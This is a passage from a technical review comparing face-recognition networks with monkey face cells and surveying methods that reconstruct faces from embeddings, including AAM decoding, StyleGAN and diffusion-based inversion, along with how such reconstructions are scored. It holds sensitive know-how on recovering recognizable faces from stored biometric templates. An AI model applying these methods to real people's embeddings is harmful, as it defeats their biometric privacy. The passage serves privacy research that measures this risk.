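The six networks cannot switch in this way because they compute each layer's activations only once per image, so a unit has no early and late response. A fixed axis therefore describes a network unit more naturally than it does a face cell. Shi and colleagues found that the axes for faces and objects were correlated in AlexNet's units, unlike in the monkey cells. However, they reproduced the reversal in a recurrent network, where units influence one another over time, by having the units inhibit each other.

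## What early and late layers keep of a face

Dong and colleagues recorded only the last few layers before the classifier, after most of the network's processing. Raman and Hosoya followed the same kind of face parameters through a whole network. They trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the VGG-Face photographs. It recognised 72.8% of new photographs, while the best networks usually exceed 90%. Its accuracy was probably lower because they had shrunk some images to a quarter of their normal width, which makes people hard to recognise. In each layer they analysed only face-selective units, which responded on average at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

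### From shape to appearance

For each unit, Raman and Hosoya computed the STA over 2,000 faces drawn by the AAM. Let S be the length of the STA's shape part (the square root of the sum of its 25 squared entries) and A the length of its appearance part. The shape preference index is then

(S − A) / (S + A)

The index is 1 for a unit that responds only to shape, −1 for a unit that responds only to appearance and 0 for a unit that favours neither. A unit with S = 3 and A = 5 has an index of −0.25. The 2,000 faces varied equally in all 50 parameters, so these STAs should be free of the tilt that probably impaired the axis model in the experiment on six networks.

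The average index fell steadily from the early layers of the network to the late ones. The last column gives the ratio between the two parts of the STA for a unit with the average index.

| | Average index | Longer part of the STA |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.12 | Shape, by a factor of 1.3 |
| Layer 3 | −0.04 | Appearance, by a factor of 1.1 |
| Layer 5 | −0.15 | Appearance, by a factor of 1.4 |
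| Layer 7 | −0.27 | Appearance, by a factor of 1.7 |
| Monkey cells, middle patches | 0.29 | Shape, by a factor of 1.8 |
| Monkey cells, AM | −0.19 | Appearance, by a factor of 1.5 |

Raman and Hosoya suggest that training neglects shape because it is relatively unimportant for telling people apart. The index alone cannot establish this, because it compares the two parts of each unit's axis and does not measure how much information the layer holds. Suppose one unit computes width + 3 × lightness and another width − 3 × lightness. Both have an index of −0.5, yet adding their activations gives twice the width.

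Another of their experiments also suggests that the upper layers keep a good deal of information about a face's shape. The researchers showed the network cartoon faces that varied in 19 features, most of them geometric, such as the distance between the eyes. In the lower layers, most units responded to only a few large features, such as the proportions of the face. Units in the upper layers tended to respond to more features, including smaller ones.

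The researchers repeated their comparisons with monkey cells on other networks, including VGG-Face and versions of AlexNet with five to nine layers. The higher layers again tended to resemble AM, but no layer matched the middle patches on every measure. Training on faces is not the only source of these patterns, since they also appeared, though less clearly, in one AlexNet trained on everyday photographs and another trained on flowers. An untrained network was mostly unlike the monkey cells but came surprisingly close on some measures, possibly because every convolutional network filters the image locally.

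### The same face from another angle

Training on faces mattered more for head angle. Like Chang and Tsao, Raman and Hosoya linked a frontal and a profile AAM so that a person had the same face vector in both views. They computed each unit's STA separately from frontal and profile faces. For each of the 50 parameters, they correlated the frontal and profile STA entries across all the units in a layer, then averaged the correlations.

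The average agreement between a unit's frontal and profile axes rose from 0.078 in layer 1 to 0.22 in layer 7, compared with 0.31 in AM. Most of the rise came from the leading appearance parameters. Even in the top layer, a unit's frontal axis predicts its profile axis poorly. Agreement was weaker in the networks trained on objects or flowers, in the five-layer network, and in one with half the usual number of filters. Tolerance of head angle seems to require both training on faces and a large enough network.

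The researchers also compared whole patterns of activations for 25 people photographed from eight angles. In layers 3 to 5, photographs from the same angle produced similar patterns, whoever they showed. In layer 7 this grouping disappeared, and the clearest similarity was between different views of the same person.

Some layers are only partly tolerant of head turns. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, found layers that respond differently to frontal and turned heads but similarly to heads turned left and right. They showed an AlexNet trained on everyday objects nine views of each of 25 faces, from one profile to the other, and measured how much the activations differed between each pair of views. They then replaced one view in each pair with its mirror view, measured the differences again,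 and correlated the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that the layer distinguishes head angles but largely ignores the direction of the turn.

For faces, the correlation stayed below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. It did not jump in an untrained AlexNet. In other trained convolutional networks, including VGG-Face, the correlation also peaked in the fully connected layers or in a layer that averages over positions. A vision transformer did not show the effect.

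Farzmahdi and colleagues trace the jump to two steps. First, many objects have matching left and right halves, and learning to recognise them leads the convolutional layers to produce mirrored activations for a mirrored image. If a filter produces (0, 1, 3) along a row for a head turned left, it produces (3, 1, 0) for the same head turned right. Second, a unit that adds up all positions with equal weights gets 4 in both cases. The researchers supported this explanation by replacing the first fully connected layer with a simple average over positions, which gave very similar correlations.

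If a layer encodes how far a head has turned but not in which direction, the best estimate of the face vector for a 45-degree turn is the average of the left and right views. An AAM would then produce the narrow, straight-ahead face described earlier. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the layer had also lost the size of the turn.

### Why early layers give better pictures

Raman and Hosoya decoded the face parameters more accurately from early layers than from later ones. They offer two explanations. Units in early layers are simple local filters, so moving a landmark or darkening a cheek directly changes the input to some of them. The activations have also gone through fewer non-linear steps, which makes them easier to decode linearly. A further reason may be that early layers usually have many more units. The early layers of VGG-Face had so many face-selective units that the researchers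 analysed a random sample of 30,000.

These explanations don't involve identity, which becomes easier to read in later layers. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed VGG-Face ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and trained a classifier on each layer to recognise them. Accuracy on photographs held out from training rose with depth and levelled off from the last convolutional layer onward. With caricatures, only the classifiers on later layers could tell people apart at all.

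Recognition can improve from an early layer to a late one while decoding gets worse, as a small example shows. Suppose that jaw width distinguishes people and that a lamp is either in front of the face (0) or to one side (1). The early layer has two units. The first computes width + 10 × lamp, and the second computes lamp. The late layer has one unit, which computes width.

| Photograph | Width | Lamp | Early layer | Late layer |
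|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, lamp in front | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Anna, lamp to one side | 1 | 1 | (11, 1) | 1 |
| Beth, lamp in front | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |

From the early layer, a linear decoder recovers the face's width and the lamp's position, so it can redraw every photograph perfectly. From the late layer it recovers only the width, so it draws every face in average lighting. In the early layer, Anna's two photographs are about 10 apart, while the photographs of Anna and Beth with the lamp in front are only 1 apart. A system that compared distances in that layer would match Anna with Beth before it matched Anna's own two photographs. In the late layer, Anna's photographs coincide and Beth's is 1 away.

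An early layer contains the information that distinguishes one person's face from another's, and a suitable calculation can extract it. Training a network to recognise people largely consists of finding such a calculation. A sharper or more accurate reconstruction from an early layer shows that the layer is still close to the image, and a reconstruction from the pixels themselves might be just as good.

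### Pixels against embeddings

Daube and colleagues made that comparison for embeddings. They decoded face shape about as accurately from the pixels as from their two autoencoders, the best of the five networks.

The decoders predicted the positions of 4,735 points on the surface of the face. The researchers fitted them to 80% of 43,200 images of randomly generated faces, used another 10% to set the strength of the regularisation and tested them on the rest. The models made much the same errors, mainly in the depth of the nose and of the outer parts of the face.

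The shape was hardest to decode from the network trained only to place images of the same person close together. This may be partly because its embedding had only 64 numbers, while those of the other four networks had 512. The classifiers and autoencoders had embeddings of equal size, and comparing them suggests that learning to redraw an image preserves more of the face's shape than learning to name the person, who may be recognisable from a few features.

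The conditions also favoured the pixels. All 43,200 faces looked straight at the camera under frontal light, so a given pixel showed nearly the same part of the face every time. In another test, Daube and colleagues used the embeddings and the pixels to predict how similar people would judge faces to be to four of their own colleagues. They fitted these models to frontal faces and tested them on faces turned by 30 degrees. The pixel model now matched people's choices less well than either autoencoder did. This test measured predicted judgements, not decoded shape, but the result makes it doubtful that pixels would do as well on faces at varied angles.

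### What embeddings keep besides identity

The finding that embeddings contain information other than identity was once surprising. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016) reported that classifiers could use the top layer of a face-recognition network to determine, with high accuracy, how far a head was turned or tilted and whether the image was a photograph or a video frame. The embeddings of poor images also clustered around the origin, whatever was wrong with the images, and quality increased with distance from it. Systems that scale every embedding to the same length, as FaceNet does, discard that distance.

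*Self-supervised learning of a facial attribute embedding from video* (2018) found that a linear readout from VGG-Face could recover expression and, to some extent, head angle, and noted that this contradicted popular belief. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) reports that each person's images form a cluster. Within that cluster, images are grouped by lighting, and within each lighting group, by viewpoint. On this account, a network recognises people by organising information about viewpoint and lighting, without having to filter it out.

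Hill and colleagues found that viewpoint and lighting affected the similarity between embeddings, but identity affected it far more. When they weakened the identity of their rendered heads by moving them at least halfway towards the average face, the effects of viewpoint and lighting stood out.

Recent measurements show that current networks also retain such information, though not all kinds equally. Leroy and colleagues used an image generator to vary one property at a time in pictures of 40 artificial people, and tracked which way each embedding moved. A network responds consistently to head angle if nearby embeddings all move in the same direction when the head turns, and inconsistently if they move in unrelated directions. In FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, the directions were least consistent for contrast and lighting and most consistent for head angle and age.

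The measure does not depend on how far the embeddings move, so it does not indicate how much each property affects recognition. It does help predict what a linear decoder can recover, because linear decoding works only when a property shifts the activations in a consistent direction. Reconstructions from these networks should therefore reproduce head angle more reliably than lighting.

Rubab and colleagues tested a wider range of properties. They used the same kind of linear map as in their reconstructions to link face embeddings to general-purpose models that can match pictures with written descriptions. This let them search a gallery of face embeddings for, say, a person wearing glasses or a smiling young woman with blond hair. They scored the results by average precision, which is 1 if every matching face ranks above all the others. Over 22 descriptions, tested on people not used to fit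 the map, the face embeddings scored between 0.46 and 0.56. The general-purpose models scored 0.51 to 0.57 when given the photographs directly, and random maps scored about 0.20. Some of these properties are correlated, so a search for blond hair may succeed partly by finding women. But the same person may wear glasses or smile in one photograph and not in another, and training doesn't reward a network for recording these differences.

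Sex normally stays the same in all of a person's photographs, so anyone who can identify the person from an embedding can also look up their sex. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPER* that an embedding which fully identifies people must therefore contain information about their sex, and that removing this information must reduce verification accuracy. The argument does not apply to head angle, lighting or expression, which a perfect embedding could discard completely.

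The same study shows that a linear readout can miss information that an embedding contains. Öztürk and colleagues trained classifiers on ArcFace embeddings from one collection of photographs and tested them on different people in another. A neural network with four hidden layers identified the person's sex with 95.8% accuracy, while a linear classifier reached 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. A method designed to remove everything a linear classifier can use lowered the linear score to 48.0% but left the neural network at 96.0%, so the information was still there. Since Hill and colleagues reached 98% with a linear readout, the linear classifier's original 65.1% may partly reflect the change of collection.

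### Do face-trained networks rely on shape?

Experiments that edit faces directly show that trained networks can be sensitive to the spacing of facial features, although the falling shape preference index might suggest that they recognise people mainly by skin tone and shading. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) either altered the spacing of the features, by moving the eyes or changing the distance between nose and mouth, or replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Both changes affected the output of two face-recognition networks, and the altered spacing affected it more.

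A year later, *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025) compared shape with surface texture. The researchers used a three-dimensional face model to make sets of a target face and two alternatives that differed from it in shape or texture. People chose the alternative that looked more like the target. The network's choice was the alternative whose activations in the last fully connected layer correlated more strongly with the target's.

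People favoured shape in 70.1% of the trials with frontal faces, and the network in 60.4%. When the alternatives were turned 22.5 degrees away from the target, people favoured it in 60.1% and the network in 58.3%. The network's preference for shape correlated with people's, at 0.51 for frontal faces and 0.46 for turned ones. The percentages depend on how much the researchers varied shape and texture, since a big enough change in texture would outweigh any change in shape. The comparison between people and the network is more reliable because both judged the same faces.

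These results are compatible with those of Raman and Hosoya because the two studies define "shape" differently. An AAM's shape parameters describe only where the landmarks lie in the picture. The height of the cheekbones or the curve of the nose also changes the shading, which is part of appearance in an AAM. In a three-dimensional model, the cheekbones' height and the nose's curve are part of the shape. A network that responded to the relief of a face through its shading would therefore have a negative shape preference index and still favour shape in Strehle and Tong's test. The two studies also used different networks, so this explanation remains to be tested.

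### What a change between layers can mean

Because each layer in a network like VGG-Face works only from the activations of the layer before it, a complete layer cannot contain any information about the face that the previous layer lacked. If the reconstruction improves from one layer to the next, the network must have made existing information easier to read linearly, or the decoder must have become easier to fit, for example because the new layer has fewer units. (The rule does not hold for a selection of units, such as the face-selective ones, since a later selection can draw on units that the earlier one left out.)

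Such improvements occurred in Raman and Hosoya's test with mixed frontal and profile faces, where only the top layer worked about equally well for both views. The lower layers contained the same information, but in a form that a single linear map could not use equally well for both.

A worse reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the network may have discarded part of the face or kept it in a non-linear form, as with sex in the ArcFace embeddings. The decoder may also be the cause, because a layer with more units than training images needs stronger regularisation. Rubab and colleagues found that ridge regression made it harder to identify people from their embeddings. It suppresses directions in which embeddings vary little, and they think those directions carry the finer details of identity.

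A non-linear decoder can reveal information that the linear one missed, but its failure would not prove that the information is gone. Decoding from the same number of units in each layer would reduce the effect of layer size, and an untrained network would again control for the architecture. Scoring the parameters separately also helps. If the error grows only in those that follow head angle and lighting, the network may be getting better at recognising people even as the reconstructed images get worse.

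Dong and colleagues found that, in the last layers of VGG-Face, layer 15 was harder to predict linearly from the face parameters than layer 14. A large loss of identity information cannot explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues could identify people about equally well from both layers, though their test used only 50 celebrities and was probably too easy to detect a small loss. More likely, layer 15 depends less linearly on the face parameters.

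## Other ways of turning activations into a face

Activations alone do not determine an image, so every reconstruction method also needs information about what faces look like. The AAM supplies it through the mean face and 50 components. Other methods take it from a single guiding picture, scans of heads or millions of photographs. Details that the activations do not determine depend on which source a method uses.

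### Searching for matching pixels

The most direct alternative uses no face model. It starts from any image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the image's embedding closer to the target. Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, tried this on a version of FaceNet that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image has 150,528 pixel values and the embedding has 128 numbers, so at any point in the search the pixels can change slightly in at least 150,400 independent directions while the embedding stays almost the same. Most images with the right embedding are not faces, and a search that only matched the embedding ended close to its starting image.

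The researchers therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

distance from the target embedding + w₁ × roughness + w₂ × distance from a guiding image

In its simplest form, roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with grey values 100, 102 and 101 has a roughness of 5, while a noisy row with values 100, 140 and 90 has a roughness of 4,100. The last term compares activations in the network's intermediate layers with those that a picture of another face produces.

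This search produced recognisable people with the pose, expression and background of the guiding image. Like the mean face in an AAM, the guiding image fills in whatever the embedding does not specify. But it can also override the embedding. When the guiding and target faces differed in sex or nationality, the result sometimes looked like the guiding face with a few of the target's features.

A closer match to the embedding did not mean a better likeness. Giving more weight to smoothness made the faces more recognisable but moved their embeddings further from the target. Zhmoginov and Sandler also trained a network to generate the face in a single pass. Its pictures looked better than those from the search, but their embeddings matched less well. The average similarity between these embeddings and the target was still between 0.75 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of real photographs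 of the same person averaged about 0.6, so a new photograph of the person would usually have scored lower than these reconstructions.

### Predicting landmarks and texture with neural networks

*Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (Cole, Belanger and colleagues, 2017) describes the method closest to the AAM one. It keeps shape and appearance separate but replaces the linear map and the principal components with neural networks. A small network predicts the positions of 65 landmarks, and a larger convolutional one predicts the colours of the face in the mean shape. A smooth warp then combines the two, as in an AAM. The input is either a FaceNet layer of 1,024 activations just before the embedding or layer 15 of VGG-Face, which Dong, Sun and Hu also decoded.

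Training penalised errors in the landmarks separately from errors in the colours. If a predicted eye had the right colour but was in the wrong place, comparing the finished pictures would push its colour towards that of the cheek. The penalty on the landmarks moved the eye instead. Training also penalised the difference between the FaceNet embeddings of the picture and the original photograph.

A convolutional network of the same capacity that did not separate landmarks from colours, as the AAM does, produced less fine detail, so the separation helps even without principal components. When the researchers predicted the colours with a single linear layer, the faces became very generic. They attributed this to the layer's inability to coordinate detail at different scales, but regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean, which may have contributed. They judged these differences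 by eye, and more detail does not necessarily make a face more accurate.

Every picture the decoder produces shows a person looking straight ahead, with a neutral expression and even lighting, whatever the input photograph looked like, because it was trained on images of that kind. Cole and colleagues kept only about 12,000 suitable photographs out of 2.6 million, averaged those of each person to even out the lighting, and blended the resulting 1,000 or so faces into a million variations. The decoder could not have drawn a turned head even if the activations encoded the angle, so its frontal pictures are no evidence that FaceNet discards head angle. However, photographs of one person from different angles produced nearly the same face, so the activations that the decoder relied on must have changed little as the head turned.

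### Adding depth

The three-dimensional morphable model, which Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter introduced in 1999, extends the AAM to whole heads. Its components describe the positions and colours of points on the surface of scanned heads, so it can draw a face from any angle. Cole and colleagues fitted this model to their frontal pictures. The 65 landmarks gave 130 coordinates, but the model has 199 shape parameters, so they needed a penalty to pull the combinations that the landmarks left undetermined towards the average face.

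Depth is the main property that the landmarks don't determine, because it hardly affects their positions when the head faces the camera. The fitted depth of the nose therefore depends almost entirely on how depth varies with the visible proportions in the scanned heads. The result can be viewed in profile, but the profile is mostly the face model's estimate. Daube and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting surface points directly from the embeddings.

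### Learning to draw from the AAM's own faces

A neural network can also learn to draw faces as an AAM does. Han, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Replicating Active Appearance Model by Generator Network*, used an AAM with 10 shape and 10 appearance parameters to draw 20,000 random faces, then trained an autoencoder on the pictures without giving it the landmarks or the parameters. The autoencoder's second half, the generator, draws a face from a list of hidden variables.

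With 100 hidden variables, a linear map from them explained 98% of the variance in the AAM parameters, and a linear map in the opposite direction explained 96%. These figures come from the training faces, but the researchers also decoded 2,000 new faces and showed close reconstructions of some of them. In another test, they gave a generator the true AAM parameters during training. It then generated new faces with an average error of 0.0113 per pixel, or about 1.4 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values still ranged from −1 to 1.

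The explicit warp is therefore not essential, since a generator can learn its effect from examples. Because the hidden variables are almost a linear transformation of the AAM parameters, the linear decoding method should work with either set. But unlike a generator trained on photographs, this one was trained only on AAM faces, so it could not add detail that the AAM lacks.

### Acceptance as a score

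Researchers who study biometric privacy want to know whether a recognizable face can be reconstructed from a stored embedding. They usually check whether a recognition system accepts the reconstruction as the same person. They choose a similarity threshold at which the system wrongly accepts a fixed share of pairs of different people, often 0.1%, and count how many reconstructions score above it.

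*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two versions of this test. In type I, the system compares the reconstruction with the photograph that produced the embedding, and in type II, with another photograph of the same person. Type I is easier because any traces of pose and lighting in the embedding also help the match, whereas in type II only what the two photographs share can help.

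Their convolutional network generated 160-by-160-pixel faces directly from FaceNet embeddings. On LFW, with 0.1% false acceptances, the best type I rate was 95.20%. The best type II rate, from a slightly different version of the network, was 58.05%, compared with 97.33% for real photographs. The reconstructions therefore captured much, but far from all, of the information FaceNet uses to identify a person.

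The score also depends on how the researchers trained the drawing network. The version that reached 58.05% in type II had additional training that compared pictures by their activations in another network. When training penalised only differences between pixels, it reached 37.09%. The embeddings were the same in both cases, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that an embedding lacks information.

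Using the same recognition network to guide the reconstruction and to score it inflates the result. All of Cole and colleagues' pictures of LFW faces passed FaceNet's test for showing the same person, but they had trained their decoder to reduce the very distance that the test measures. Without that part of the training, about 2% failed. Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, found much larger differences in two older methods that search for an image with a matching embedding. They replaced one photograph in each same-person pair from LFW with a reconstruction, and measured how accurately two networks sorted all the pairs. The method that had matched FaceNet embeddings scored 95.45% with FaceNet but 82.43% with ArcFace. The one that had matched ArcFace embeddings scored 89.10% with ArcFace and 75.07% with FaceNet.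 (Half of the pairs show different people and contained only real photographs, which keeps all these scores high.)

Scoring with a different network reduces this problem, and *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) requires it for every reconstruction. Whether a reconstruction counts as a success still depends on the threshold. That study accepts an ArcFace similarity to the target of at least 0.1051, which gives the equal error rate on its validation images. *Towards Generating High Definition Face Images from Deep Templates* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2021) requires 0.4008, which keeps false acceptances on LFW at 0.1%. A similarity of 0.2 would count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second, although the two used different ArcFace models and images.

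### Lifelike pictures of the wrong person

Dong, Jin and colleagues generated faces with StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on 70,000 photographs that turns an input of 512 numbers into a convincing portrait of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They trained a small non-linear network to predict this input from an ArcFace embedding, using 3.2 million faces generated by StyleGAN2.

The type I rate was only 1.42% at 0.1% false acceptances and 10.11% at 1%. The 46.08% that the researchers highlight requires a threshold that also accepts 10% of strangers. Yet commercial software for detecting fake faces passed 50.7% of the portraits as real, against 1.77% of the pictures from Mai and colleagues' network. The portraits looked much more like photographs than those pictures did but much less like the right people, although the acceptance rates come from different recognition networks and are not strictly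 comparable.

### Diffusion models

Most of the recent methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image remains. Kansy and colleagues were the first to use one to reconstruct faces from embeddings. During training, their model received a noisy photograph together with the embedding of the clean one and learned to predict the noise. The embedding helps because it indicates, for example, the shape of the face. To reconstruct a face, the model starts from pure noise and uses the embedding at every step. Different starting noise gives pictures with different poses, expressions and backgrounds. In the same LFW test as before, these reconstructions scored 99.20% with ArcFace, against 99.83% for real photographs.

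In *Arc2Face* (2024), Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to draw faces from ArcFace embeddings alone. They trained it on 42 million photographs because common high-resolution collections contained too few people. According to *Arc2Avatar* (2025), the model converts the embedding's 512 numbers into the form Stable Diffusion normally uses for text descriptions and produces a face of 512 by 512 pixels.

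Arc2Face works directly only with embeddings from one network. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) extended it to other networks with a single linear map from one network's embeddings to another's. They also scored earlier methods under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings that were accepted on LFW at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%.

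| Picture | Accepted by ArcFace | Accepted by HRNet, a different network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of the same person | 96.40 | 78.43 |
| Mai and colleagues' convolutional network | 61.66 | 7.77 |
| Regression onto the input of StyleGAN2 | 28.21 | 1.70 |
| A later method using StyleGAN3 | 77.13 | 28.45 |
| A later convolutional network | 90.67 | 56.62 |
| Linear map and Arc2Face | 95.71 | 76.24 |

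The later convolutional network drew unrealistic faces at low resolution, yet ArcFace and HRNet accepted more of them than of the faces from StyleGAN3. Realism and acceptance therefore do not always go together, though Arc2Face achieves both. In the ArcFace column, the comparison with real photographs favors the reconstructions, because ArcFace compared them with the original embedding, as in a type I test. The StyleGAN2 method scored 28.21% here and 1.42% in the original study at the same nominal false acceptance rate, so scores from different studies are a poor basis for ranking methods.

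*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) used a non-linear map to translate embeddings into inputs for another diffusion model. For 1,000 people not used to train the map, four recognition networks accepted an average of 83.7% of the reconstructions at a 1% false acceptance rate. The individual networks' rates ranged from 65.7% to 99.2% on the same pictures. When the researchers gave the generator the untranslated embeddings, the average fell to 7.5%, so the likeness depended on the information in the embedding and not just on the generator's ability to produce faces. The head angle came from the text prompt, which asked for a frontal portrait in every reconstruction.

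Other recent methods differ mainly in how they connect the embedding to the generator. *DiffMI* (2025) searches for a suitable input to a diffusion model that has never received embeddings, and *GMoE-FTI* (2026) trains one system to reconstruct faces from several kinds of recognition network. GMoE-FTI is explicitly trained to produce pictures whose embeddings match the target, so scoring them with the same recognition network would again overstate their quality.

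### Which details come from the embedding?

Kansy and colleagues use a standard result from probability to describe the problem. In logarithms it reads

log p(image | embedding) = log p(embedding | image) + log p(image) + constant

The first term on the right measures how well an image fits the embedding, and the second measures how common images like it are. An unconstrained search over pixels uses only the first term, so it finds noise. A generator learns the second term from photographs. If two images fit the embedding equally well, only the generator's training determines which one is chosen.

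Suppose that an embedding fits a bearded and a clean-shaven version of a face equally well, and that 20% of similar faces in the training photographs have beards. A regression onto appearance parameters draws the average, a chin with a fifth of a beard's darkness. An ideal diffusion model draws a full beard in 20% of its pictures and a clean chin in the rest. If a beard counts as 1 and a clean chin as 0, the expected squared errors are

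average: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

random draw: 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

A random draw from the plausible faces always has twice the expected squared error of their average, not just in this example. The average looks less real, but its faint shadow is a sign that the beard is uncertain. A beard drawn by the diffusion model looks equally sharp whether or not the embedding specified it.

Generating many pictures from one embedding, each from different noise, helps to tell the two apart. If the beard appears in only some of the pictures, the embedding does not determine it. A detail that appears in all of them is harder to interpret, because the generator may have learned to associate it with something else. Kansy and colleagues report that their model can add make-up or clothing associated with a demographic group. If every picture of a woman shows lipstick, the embedding may encode only her sex. A better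 test would be to generate pictures from embeddings of women photographed with and without lipstick, and check whether lipstick appears more often for the first group.

It can also be unclear why a reconstruction lacks a detail. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that their reconstructions sometimes had the wrong age or ethnicity and often failed to reproduce extreme poses and expressions. They suggest that the embeddings may contain too little information about these attributes. But Leroy and colleagues found that changes in age and head angle shift embeddings in especially consistent directions, so the linear map or the generator may have lost the information instead. Predicting age directly from the same embeddings would help decide between these explanations.

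*AIFR* (2026) estimates a person's usual embedding from an anime portrait and gives it to Arc2Face, which draws a photorealistic face. The portrait contains no real skin texture, so the pores and fine wrinkles in the result must come from the generator. If the source were an ordinary photograph, a viewer could mistake the same pores for detail that the network had retained. An AAM with 50 parameters cannot draw pores, and every difference between its picture and the mean face comes from decoded parameters that researchers can check against the true values.

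## How to judge whether a reconstruction is right

Dong and colleagues compared their reconstructions with the rendered faces by eye and found them similar. This is weak evidence that a decoder works, because an AAM can produce a face that looks right from activations that carry little information about the person, and viewers often overlook differences that matter for identity.

### Why a convincing face proves little

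The AAM produces a plausible face from almost any moderate input. Even if a decoder didn't use the activations and picked all 50 parameters at random from the usual range, the resulting image would still have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, with natural shading. Chang and Tsao generated the 2,000 faces they showed their monkeys in much the same way.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) measure how strongly a convincing picture supports a reconstruction by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a picture looks convincing if it really reflects the target, divided by the probability that it looks convincing if it does not. They illustrate it with pictures reconstructed from brain scans. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic but so do 90% of spurious ones, the ratio is about 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the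 test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions pass it 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio is 90.

Resemblance to the target is better evidence than realism, but rendered faces already look alike. In the network study, they have no hair, neck or background, which removes some of the most obvious differences between people. If the decoder has recovered only the head angle and lighting, its picture of a woman lit from the left will look much like any other woman lit from the left.

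A handful of published examples may also be unrepresentative. Suppose one uninformative picture in 50 resembles its target well enough to convince a reader. If researchers make 20 such pictures and publish the best one, the chance that it will convince a reader is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Even if a genuine method always produced at least one convincing picture in 20, it would be only about three times as likely as an uninformative method to yield a convincing published example. Dong and colleagues show two faces and do not explain how they chose them.

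### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Judging whether a reconstruction shows the right person is a form of face matching, and people are bad at it when they do not know the person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested thirty officers at the Sydney passport office, whose work includes comparing faces with photographs. Students came to the officers' desks, and the officers compared each student with a photograph on a laptop, which showed either that student or a similar-looking student of the same sex. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones, although the photographs were only a few days old and the false ones came from a small and varied group.

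In another test, officers and students compared new photographs with pictures that were two years old or came from official documents. They correctly judged 70.9% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. On a standard test that uses photographs taken minutes apart with different cameras, the officers averaged 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population and 50% for guessing. Years of experience made no difference. Some individuals made no errors and others scored below 70%, so the verdict on a reconstruction could depend on who judges it.

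These error rates do not apply directly to reconstructions, because a reconstruction usually shows the same head angle and lighting as its target. This removes some of the differences that make two photographs of one person hard to match, but it also removes differences that help viewers tell two people apart.

In *Understanding face matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2022) asked 71 students whether each of 60 pairs of photographs showed one person or two, then had them rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. For pairs that showed different people, accuracy correlated at −0.79 with similarity, so the more alike two strangers looked, the more often the students took them for the same person. Students who made this mistake gave the pair an average rating of 3.93, against 2.97 from those who answered correctly. Perceived similarity was thus related to the students' decisions, whether right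 or wrong. A viewer who finds a reconstruction similar to its target will tend to accept it as the same person, but would tend to accept a similar-looking stranger too.

### How different faces look and how far apart they are

The most visible error in a picture need not be the one that matters for identity. Suppose one decoder lights the face from the wrong side, changing 5,000 pixels by 40 grey levels each. Another gets the lighting right but places the eyes too far apart, changing only 200 pixels by the same amount. The first picture has 25 times the squared pixel error and looks much worse, but the second may look like a different person.

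Measuring error in a face model's parameters instead of in pixels makes sense only if faces that are farther apart in the model also look more different to people. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (2022), Jozwik, O’Keeffe and colleagues tested this with 26 people and 232 pairs of faces. The faces came from the Basel Face Model, a 3D model based on scans of 200 adults. Participants dragged eight pairs at a time up or down a large touchscreen, with identical faces at the bottom and the most different ones at the top. They also marked the height below which a pair's two faces seemed to show the same person.

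The judged difference rose with the distance in the face model, and an S-shaped curve fitted the relation slightly better than a straight line (0.86 against 0.82). Viewers were most sensitive to changes in distance when two faces were moderately far apart, and less sensitive when they were very close or very far apart. They also often judged moderately distant faces to be the same person, perhaps because people have to allow for ageing, changes in weight and suntans. A reconstruction can therefore pass for the right person despite a considerable error in its parameters. If a decoder improves from very poor to poor, its reconstructions may not look any better.

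Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 ways of measuring the difference between two faces. Distances between VGG-Face activations predicted people's judgements best, and distances in an AAM were not significantly worse. Raw pixel distances did less well than the leading measures. This supports measuring errors in AAM parameters, at least for faces like those in the study, which all looked straight ahead under the same lighting.

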